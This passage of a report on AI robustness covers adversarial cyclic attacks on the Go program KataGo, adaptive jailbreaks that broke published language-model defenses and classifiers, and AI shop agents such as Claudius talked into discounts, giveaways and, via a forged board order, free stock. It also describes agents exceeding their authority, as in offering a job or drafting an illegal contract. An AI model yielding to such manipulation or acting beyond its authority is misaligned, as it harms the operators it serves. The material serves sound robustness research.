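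This circle breaks the assumption behind ordinary ratings, that one number per player is enough to predict who beats whom. The adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, although it had never trained against either and its search modeled both as KataGo. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Tony Wang estimated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top human, as the adversary did against ELF OpenGo, would normally rank among the best 250 or so. Yet Wang, who calls himself a weak amateur, could beat the adversary.

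People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each was set to 100,000 visits per move.

Pelrine even won after giving the KGS program a nine-stone handicap, which let it start with nine extra stones on the board. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with that handicap would beat virtually any opponent, human or machine. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several top programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. An attacker can therefore find a weakness in a downloadable program and use it against a program that isn't available to download.

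### Why a ring confuses the network

David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in the same LessWrong discussion. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer every point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbors, and information from further away has to pass through many layers. Wu suggested that the network learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. If a stone with one liberty of its own receives a total of three from the east, it passes four to the west.

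This way of counting liberties works when a group branches like a tree, because there is only one path between any two of its stones. In a ring, the same liberties can be counted again as the total is passed around. KataGo might then count ten or fifteen liberties for a ring that has only five left, and so leave it undefended.

A correct method would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn and uses more of the network's capacity. Wu argued that KataGo's training did little to reward learning this. He estimated that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the simple method almost always works. A notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common and cause no trouble.

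The post's author doubted that this fully explained the error, since KataGo can solve simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that the error often disappears when he edits a position to break the ring, even if the group inside remains surrounded. He also tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged rings. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, which completed a ring, and found that a few channels in one layer of KataGo's network responded very differently to them.

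Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the general idea. He said he had no idea whether a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, would have the same problem.

### Three attempts at a defense

The LessWrong post left open how serious the weakness was. KataGo might almost have the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could fix. Or it might always be possible to train a new adversary, no matter how many weaknesses the developers fixed. Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses, and new attacks beat all of them. The table shows the computation used for each attack, including the training of any earlier adversary it was built on, as a share of the computation used to train the defended program.

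| Defended program | Attack that still won | Program's visits per move | Attack's win rate | Attack's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
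| KataGo after nine rounds | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

**Training on known positions.** In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its practice games to start from positions with a cyclic attack under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

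Tseng and colleagues attacked later networks with more of this training, and one of their adversaries exploited a weakness that did not involve rings. In the gift attack, KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones for no reason and then needs to capture one back. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids.

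Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attack no longer won any games, and the cyclic attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%. The researchers then adapted an older cyclic adversary for 293 GPU-days, using less than 1% of the computation used to train the May network. The adversary learned to build a larger, longer ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

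The second defense alternated between training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training against. But the ninth adversary, trained against the final version of KataGo, still beat it often. The rings in different rounds looked to people like slight variations on one idea, and anyone who could stop one could stop them all, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately.

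The researchers also trained a new adversary that had taken no part in the nine rounds. It developed the atari attack, named after the Go term for a group with one liberty left. This adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari while KataGo builds a ring with several narrow links. When the adversary threatens to cut one of the links, KataGo protects the link instead of capturing one of the exposed stones, and loses the ring on the next move. The attack won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds provided some protection.

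That protection made the network somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The KataGo network from before the nine rounds won 66% of its games against the defended one. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them, so a developer needs much more computation to discover the next weakness than to fix a known one.

The third defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained it from scratch on games against itself. It reached ninth place on KGS and won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary had never played the transformer but won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. An adapted version won 78% when the transformer used 65,536. Adapting the adversary took 73% as much computation as training the transformer. The table's figure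 of 467% is misleading because it includes the original adversary's training against KataGo, and because the transformer had trained only briefly.

The transformer also misjudged a ring on a small 11-by-11 board. In a position that Black should win, it gave White an average winning chance of 80%. When the researchers moved one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 2%. Convolution therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Wu's point about rare data may still hold, because the transformer also learned only from its own games. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent that makes rings matter. They also cite separate work in which a network combining convolution with a transformer was more robust to cyclic positions but still vulnerable.

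With more training, the transformer became stronger at ordinary Go but more vulnerable to the original adversary. The same happened to a convolutional network that the researchers trained for comparison.

Pelrine tried several of the new attacks by hand. He could make the gift attack work only when KataGo barely searched, and he needed more than 20 attempts to win with one of the cyclic attacks at 512 visits. But he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt using the larger ring. He found the transformer the easiest to beat.

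The evidence so far falls between the post's two possibilities. Researchers kept finding new attacks, but nearly all the reliable ones were cyclic, so a better defense against rings might remove most of the problem. The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024. The project began releasing larger and stronger networks that same month, but the researchers did not attack those.

### Three ways to define robustness in Go

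Tseng and colleagues defined robustness in three ways, which they think could also apply to more general AI systems.

**Human robustness** means that the system does not fail where a person would succeed. A hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game can hand any of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust if there is no decision where that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better. The observer chooses the moment because the person could not be expected to know when the program is about to fail. None of the defended programs met this standard, since an amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time. A stricter standard would replace the amateur with a professional or a world champion.

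**Training-compute robustness** is the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the program at a chosen rate while using no more computation per move. It can be expressed as a share of the computation used to train the program. For an adversary that wins half its games, the share can't exceed 100%, because anyone could repeat the original training and get an equal opponent. Tests can only set an upper limit on the share, based on the successful attack that has needed the least training so far. For the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits, that limit is 9%.

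**Inference-compute robustness** is how quickly the program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. As a baseline, the researchers measured how quickly the program improves with extra search against a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. All the defended programs improved more slowly than this baseline against the strongest cyclic attacks. Some did fairly well against the gift and atari attacks, though a person would not have needed any extra time.

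Human robustness is the closest of the three to what a definition of general intelligence would need, because it requires only that a system avoid mistakes people would not make, not that it be unbeatable. Whether a program meets the standard also depends on which opponents the researchers include.

### What it takes to beat KataGo at ordinary Go

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against KataGo by two games to one. He began each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in a Guangzhou newspaper. Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute while Shin was thinking.

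Shin lost the first game badly. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese account based on the Korean news agency Yonhap. Before the match, many in the Go world thought even one win would be a success for him. His win in the second game made him the first professional to beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap in an official match, according to IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026).

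He won by protecting his initial lead. In the second game he chose a long opening sequence, the Flying Dagger, that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. In the third he avoided large fights. These are sound tactics for a player with a lead over a stronger opponent, and the reports describe no trick that a weaker player could copy.

The best player in the world needed a two-stone advantage to beat KataGo narrowly, whereas Pelrine, an amateur, had beaten it after giving it nine stones. The results are not directly comparable, because they are at least three years apart and KataGo had trained against cyclic attacks in the meantime.

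### Is KataGo superhuman?

The LessWrong post originally claimed that Go had been "unsolved". Readers objected that a game is solved only when someone knows the result of perfect play, a standard that chess and Go programs have never met. The author renamed the post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, but the new title was also controversial.

One commenter argued that a person had not really beaten KataGo, because a computer had found the strategy, using 7% to 14% of the computation behind KataGo, and a person had only carried it out. The post's author replied that chess players routinely prepare with computers and still get credit for their wins. Nobody can memorize every continuation, the author added, so the computer has to supply a general idea that the player can apply to new positions, much as a human coach would. The commenter still doubted that a win should count if it depended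 on millions of queries to a simulated champion.

The same commenter suggested that the weakness might be specific to KataGo, but withdrew the suggestion after Tony Wang described the results against other programs. When another reader asked whether Pelrine had beaten a weakened version, someone answered that the program was "strongly superhuman unless exploited by someone who knows its weakness, apparently".

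That answer is accurate, but "superhuman" has two meanings in it. KataGo is far better than any person at ordinary Go, which is what most people mean by the word. It does not meet the Superhuman level that Morris and colleagues define, which requires outperforming every person who might play it. Whether the attacker used a computer matters less than the commenter suggested, because the method is now public and a strong amateur can learn it.

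The computer did matter for discovering the weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its trouble with rings before their adversary did. KataGo might therefore have passed a robustness test in which skilled people looked for weaknesses unaided, even for three years.

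## Jailbreaks of frontier language models

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with a cyberattack. Testers can't calculate a model's exploitability, so they measure how often jailbreak attempts succeed, or how long experts take to find one that works. Leading developers have made their models much harder to jailbreak since 2024, but skilled attackers still succeed. A jailbroken model usually does the forbidden task well, whereas KataGo under attack loses the game it was built to win. People therefore disagree about whether a jailbreak reveals any lack of intelligence.

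### Twelve published defenses

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defenses for language models. Some were designed to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an AI agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. The developers of most of these defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

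| Approach | Defense | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Add instructions or markers to the model's input | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Train the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Put a separate filter before or after the model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
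| Run a hidden check that the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | 76% to 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | Above 80% |

The Data Sentinel figure measures how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's. The rows are not directly comparable because Nasr and colleagues mostly evaluated each defense on its original test.

In a standard benchmark, as few as 1% of known attacks got past Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% got past MetaSecAlign. But an automated search that adjusted its attempts based on the results beat all three defenses more than 95% of the time.

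Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defenses. The participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Collectively, they broke every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search broke 69%. A scenario counted as broken if any one participant succeeded, so this result is weak evidence of how well a typical participant did. People were still the stronger attackers here, unlike in Go, where a computer found the weakness that enthusiasts and professionals had missed for years, and in image recognition, where simple algorithms have long been better than any person at finding attacks.

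The attackers had generous access, and some could see a filter's confidence score. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers didn't know how the defense worked and 95% when they had full knowledge of it. Nasr and colleagues also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much computing power it would take. They agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and a casual user would do much worse than the attackers in these tests.

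### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates robustness

A test on a fixed list of known jailbreaks measures the fraction that get a forbidden answer from the model. An adaptive attacker needs only one input that works, whether or not it is on the list. A developer who blocks every jailbreak on the list brings the fraction to zero, but may leave as many working inputs outside the list as before.

Known jailbreaks are a biased sample of the attacks a model will face. Developers often use them to build a defense and then test it on similar ones, so the defense may recognize little beyond those examples. Real attackers choose their inputs after seeing the defense and have no reason to stay close to the examples. Similarly, in Go, KataGo learned to stop the known cyclic attack and then lost to a version with a larger ring.

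Nasr and colleagues found that defenses whose only reported evidence is near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. Adaptive testing can't prove a defense secure either, because a defense that withstands a strong attack may still be breakable, just as a poker program that beats local best response may still be exploitable.

An outside test of newer models, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), found the same difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were then Anthropic's two most capable public models. The testers used four families of automated attack to seek answers to 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each apparent success was real. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked. Most of the successes came from attacks that adapted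 to the model's replies, and the strongest of these succeeded against Opus 4.8 on about 11% of requests. Nasr and colleagues warn that AI judges can be wrong, so they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

A success rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers include. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests models before and after release, also measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information over many exchanges with the model, which excludes a single offensive reply.

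By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but finding them was taking longer. For biological misuse, the time required rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours (uktech.news, 2025).

The increase did not extend to every kind of request. Davies reports that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes the difference to the developers' investment in a few categories. This difference also explains why a model can look very robust in its developer's tests while users post its toxic replies online. Protection also varies widely between developers.

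These hours are for skilled testers with unusual access. For UK AISI's tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes, the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for misuse, and versions of the models with some guardrails removed. It also switched off some protections so the testers could examine others separately. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer. But a popular model has far more attackers than UK AISI has staff, and once one attacker publishes a working jailbreak, everyone else can copy it in minutes until the developer blocks it.

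### Anthropic's classifiers and the public challenge

Anthropic's main defense against universal jailbreaks is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check the main model's inputs and outputs. As *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains, developers write a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, use it to generate large numbers of artificial examples, and train the classifiers on those examples. When a new threat appears, they can revise the constitution and generate more. The output classifier checks a reply while the main model is still writing it, and the input classifier helps catch attempts to get around the output classifier.

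Anthropic first tested a prototype in a private bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it, and none found a universal jailbreak. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a more permissive version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Four got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

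Participants in the public challenge did find a jailbreak, but it took a large number of people. The total time they spent can't be compared directly with UK AISI's five hours, because it includes everyone who took part, regardless of their skill or how soon they gave up.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes the successor. One of its classifiers reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it, because the earlier system missed some harmful replies by examining them in isolation. Lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to ones that use more computation. This and other changes cut computation to a fortieth of what it would be if the most intensive classifier read everything. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that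 were as detailed as an unprotected model's, though attacks may have succeeded on some of the eight.

### The models of 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that hand risky requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this affects under 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after the launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

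A jailbreak technique also prompted the US government to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that when Fable 5 returned at the start of July, it had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. This result covers only one known attack, so it gives little indication of how well the classifier would block new ones.

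Disputes over what counts as a real jailbreak led Anthropic to draft a severity scale with its industry partners. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which does not rule out less serious ones. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, noticed that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests had run on the weaker model that takes over risky requests, so the attackers did not get the stronger model's help.

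OpenAI's safeguards have also improved but still fail. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model). OpenAI blocked those specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. In the same card, OpenAI reported that the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in that series, blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models.

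GPT-6 Astra did better, refusing 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. How much this slows an attacker depends on how many attempts they get. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts for misuse, but the calculation shows how a model can refuse most jailbreak attempts and still be jailbroken quickly.

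According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports that jailbreak resistance got worse in the company's next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI therefore changed the models' boundaries for high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz says only partly solved the problem. The two models were also the most capable at cybersecurity that OpenAI had released.

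Developers can also make a model harder to jailbreak by having it refuse more requests, but this makes it less useful to ordinary users. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and paddo calculated that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. It lost those points on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. Evaluations of jailbreak resistance should therefore also report how often the model wrongly refuses requests.

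### Failures of competence and failures of policy

Attacks on KataGo make it play badly when its goal is to win, so they expose a failure of competence. A jailbroken language model typically has a failure of policy instead, because it does something well that its developer wanted it to refuse. According to Penligent, the jailbreaks that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 worked through long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, and they appeared not to lower the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks. Davies's description of a universal jailbreak even requires competence, since the information has to be accurate.

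This supports the view that a jailbreak is not a failure of intelligence. A chemist who agrees to make drugs for a gang is no worse at chemistry than one who refuses. Testers also treat intelligence and resistance to jailbreaks separately. UK AISI switched off GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber safeguards when measuring its hacking ability on a simulated company network, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on.

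Extreme cases also suggest that resistance to jailbreaks isn't part of intelligence. A model with no rules about what to refuse can't be jailbroken, and neither can a useless model that refuses everything. Neither is more intelligent than a model that helps with most things and is occasionally jailbroken. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as "the same underlying model", with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards only on Fable. If resistance to jailbreaks were part of intelligence, one set of parameters would have two levels of intelligence, unless the definition applied to the whole product, including its classifiers. It would also be odd to call a model more intelligent on biology than on other topics if jailbreaking it took five hours on biology and ten minutes on the others.

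The opposing view is that recognizing manipulation is itself a cognitive skill. Developers ask a model to help with legitimate requests and refuse the rest, and someone who disguises a harmful request makes that task harder. A receptionist who wants to keep thieves out but lets one in has misjudged him. Likewise, a chemist who is tricked into making an ingredient for a bomb has failed to understand what he was doing, unlike a chemist who knowingly makes it for a gang.

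Which view is right about a particular jailbreak depends on whether the model was deceived. Success rates don't show this, because they count models that misread a request together with models that understood it and complied anyway. Testers could learn more by showing the finished exchange to a fresh copy of the same model and asking whether the exchange breaks the developer's rules. If the copy can't tell, the model lacks an ability that the task requires, but if the copy sees the problem, the model had the ability and didn't use it. The second result may still count against the model, because people who know better but let a stranger talk them into anything have poor judgment, and many would count judgment as part of general intelligence.

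The success of small classifiers suggests that many jailbreaks are of the second kind. If a small model can spot most harmful exchanges, a frontier model should have more than enough capacity to do so. The evidence is indirect, though, because developers train the classifiers specifically for this task, and a classifier that reads a reply in context has the advantage of seeing what the request led to.

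Some of the recent improvement looks like a better ability to notice manipulation. OpenAI improved how Astra's safeguards handle context from more than one conversation, and it is more cautious with accounts it considers risky. A human receptionist does something similar when she recognizes a visitor from earlier in the week. Much of this happens in software around the model, so it is unclear whether it counts toward the model's intelligence, as with a poker agent that gets its moves from a solver.

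### What external filters can't do

If a separate system could always catch harmful requests, a developer could build the most capable model possible and leave the judgment to the filter. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this can't work in general. Their main theorem, about filters that check prompts, makes four assumptions:

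- Harmless prompts come from a source that can produce a great many different ones, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic because a filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and would then need a filter of its own.
- The filter's developers can send the model prompts and see its answers, but the filter has no access to the model's parameters or internal workings.
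- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic messages that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open. Cryptographers proposed a way to build them in 1996, and its security rests on an unproved assumption about how fast anyone can do a certain calculation.

Under these assumptions, for any source of harmless prompts, there is a model for which some source produces harmful prompts that no filter of this kind can tell from the harmless ones. This is because the model has time to solve a puzzle that the filter doesn't have time to solve.

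Two other theorems cover much slower filters, including any that run in polynomial time, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker through cryptographic keys. Another theorem covers filters that check the model's answers. For any model, there is a second model that is about as fast and gives harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs longer than the model. This result applies where harm is hard to judge from the answer, as with a business plan whose bad effects would appear only later.

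The theorems are about what could exist, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. The proof doesn't show that Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra resembles that model. It also doesn't show how often real filters fail, so it is compatible with testers failing to break the *Constitutional Classifiers++* system in 1,700 hours. Ball and colleagues answer that seemingly artificial weaknesses have become real ones before, and cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network in which thieves took more than $60 million. That is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone, though it doesn't show that any particular filter will fail.

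The theorems also don't cover safeguards that monitor a model's internal activity, so they don't establish whether such safeguards work. The system that Perez and Sharma describe includes linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to this activity, and OpenAI added similar activation classifiers to GPT-5.6.

Ball and colleagues conclude that an aligned AI system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment". The claim must be limited to aligned systems, because their proof depends on a powerful model that follows harmful instructions and therefore has intelligence without judgment. The theorems show that a filter much weaker than the model can't be guaranteed to supply the missing judgment. This gives developers who want a safe system a reason to build resistance to manipulation into the model itself, but it does not show that a model without such resistance lacks general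 intelligence.

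## AI agents that run shops and trade with strangers

Since 2025, companies have put AI agents in charge of vending machines, a shop and a café, where customers and staff can try to cheat them. When a customer talks an agent into selling at a loss, the agent does its own job badly. That makes the failure harder to treat as only a security problem than a jailbreak, after which a chatbot usually does the forbidden task well. The agents have also lost a good deal of money through ordinary bad decisions, so only their losses to manipulation are evidence about robustness.

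### Project Vend

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers online and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, also played the wholesaler. The full history of the business was too long for the model to process at once, so Claudius kept notes.

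The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but employees persuaded it to issue numerous discount codes. Other customers then used those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

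One employee asked why Claudius offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, but the shop loses money whatever the cause. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, the return of the discounts is also evidence of poor learning, since Claudius had notes and still granted the same request.

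Many other errors involved no manipulation. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

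The largest drop in the shop's value came from metal cubes, which Claudius bought in quantity and sold at a loss. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others joined in. Nobody had to deceive Claudius about the price, because it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Anthropic doesn't break down the losses, so the share due to manipulation is unknown.

### Better business, new tricks

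For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic counts these procedures among the most effective changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with losses became rare.

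Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite Cash's involvement. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

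The fall in discounts is weak evidence of greater robustness, because the attackers had changed their behavior too. Anthropic notes that employees had grown tired of pressing for deals and moved on to other tricks, several of which worked:

- **A false vote count.** During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". He or she gave no evidence, but Claudius accepted the claim. After a suggestion to change the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir was now the actual chief executive, and Anthropic had to intervene.
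- **An illegal contract.** An engineer proposed fixing a price now for onions to be bought in January. Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents each, until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures.
- **A report of theft.** When an employee said people were taking items without paying, Claudius offered that employee a job as security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum.

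The vote count is the clearest case of manipulation, because Claudius accepted a self-serving claim it could have checked. The other two cases were partly due to missing knowledge or poor judgment, which an honest customer could also have exposed. Anthropic concluded that Claudius had become much better at business with customers acting in good faith, but that a wide gap remained between "capable" and "completely robust".

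Neither phase included a human shopkeeper facing the same customers, so there is no human baseline. The employees could also keep trying for months at no risk to themselves. An ordinary shopkeeper can ban a customer who cheats, and most customers wouldn't spend their time inventing votes.

### The newsroom trial

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees were losing interest in tricking Claudius, so the company let Wall Street Journal reporters test the setups from both phases. The reporters, who were strangers to the project, set out to manipulate the agent. They got it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), and the business went bankrupt.

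Joanna Stern described the methods in the newspaper's own account, *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). One reporter spent a long conversation persuading the first version of Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then held a giveaway. Another invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told Claudius it had broken the rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius also agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

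The second version, supervised by Seymour Cash, held out better at first. A reporter then produced a forged document in which the company's board suspended Cash's authority and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Cash, and after the two agents discussed it, Cash accepted the board's supposed decision and everything became free again.

The forgery is a familiar kind of business fraud. A human employee might also have obeyed a convincing order from the board, but would probably have phoned someone first, especially if the order came from a customer who wanted free snacks. Claudius and Cash could also have asked Andon Labs, but they did not reliably check claims with someone other than the person who benefited from them.

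### The San Francisco shop

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs moved from vending machines to whole shops and cafés within a year. In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market in San Francisco and put Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, in charge. Luna had a $100,000 budget and controlled hiring, ordering, prices and schedules.

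Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, citing the German magazine Spiegel, reports that Luna had just under $62,000 left of the original $100,000, which makes the loss about $38,000. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot saw a balance of $60,000 on the shop's screens in September. Huxiu reports that the shop lost $62,000 in four months, but it appears to confuse the loss with the money remaining.

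The shop had taken in about $25,000 from 800 sales and spent about $26,000 on AI computation alone. Rent and wages are also high, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Andon Labs. A shop with so few sales would struggle to cover these costs even if every customer were honest.

Luna's poor decisions made matters worse. It first wanted customers to ask for each price by phone instead of using price tags, but the human staff overruled it. It charged $48 for a book labeled $25. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes early visitors finding a random assortment of goods and far too many candles. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* also describes scheduling problems and large, unnecessary orders. After four months, Luna still had no permits for the shop's sign and awning.

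The clearest sign that people take advantage of Luna comes from its own staff. In August it fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, left the shop unattended and charged snacks to its credit card. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. Another employee told Pirate Wires that this was the easiest job he had ever had, and called his manager "a damn near non-entity".

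Snacks and missed hours make up only a small part of the $38,000, and none of these accounts describes anyone studying Luna to find a trick that works. The shop is therefore mainly evidence of weak average-case performance, and we can infer little from it about how Luna would do against a determined swindler.

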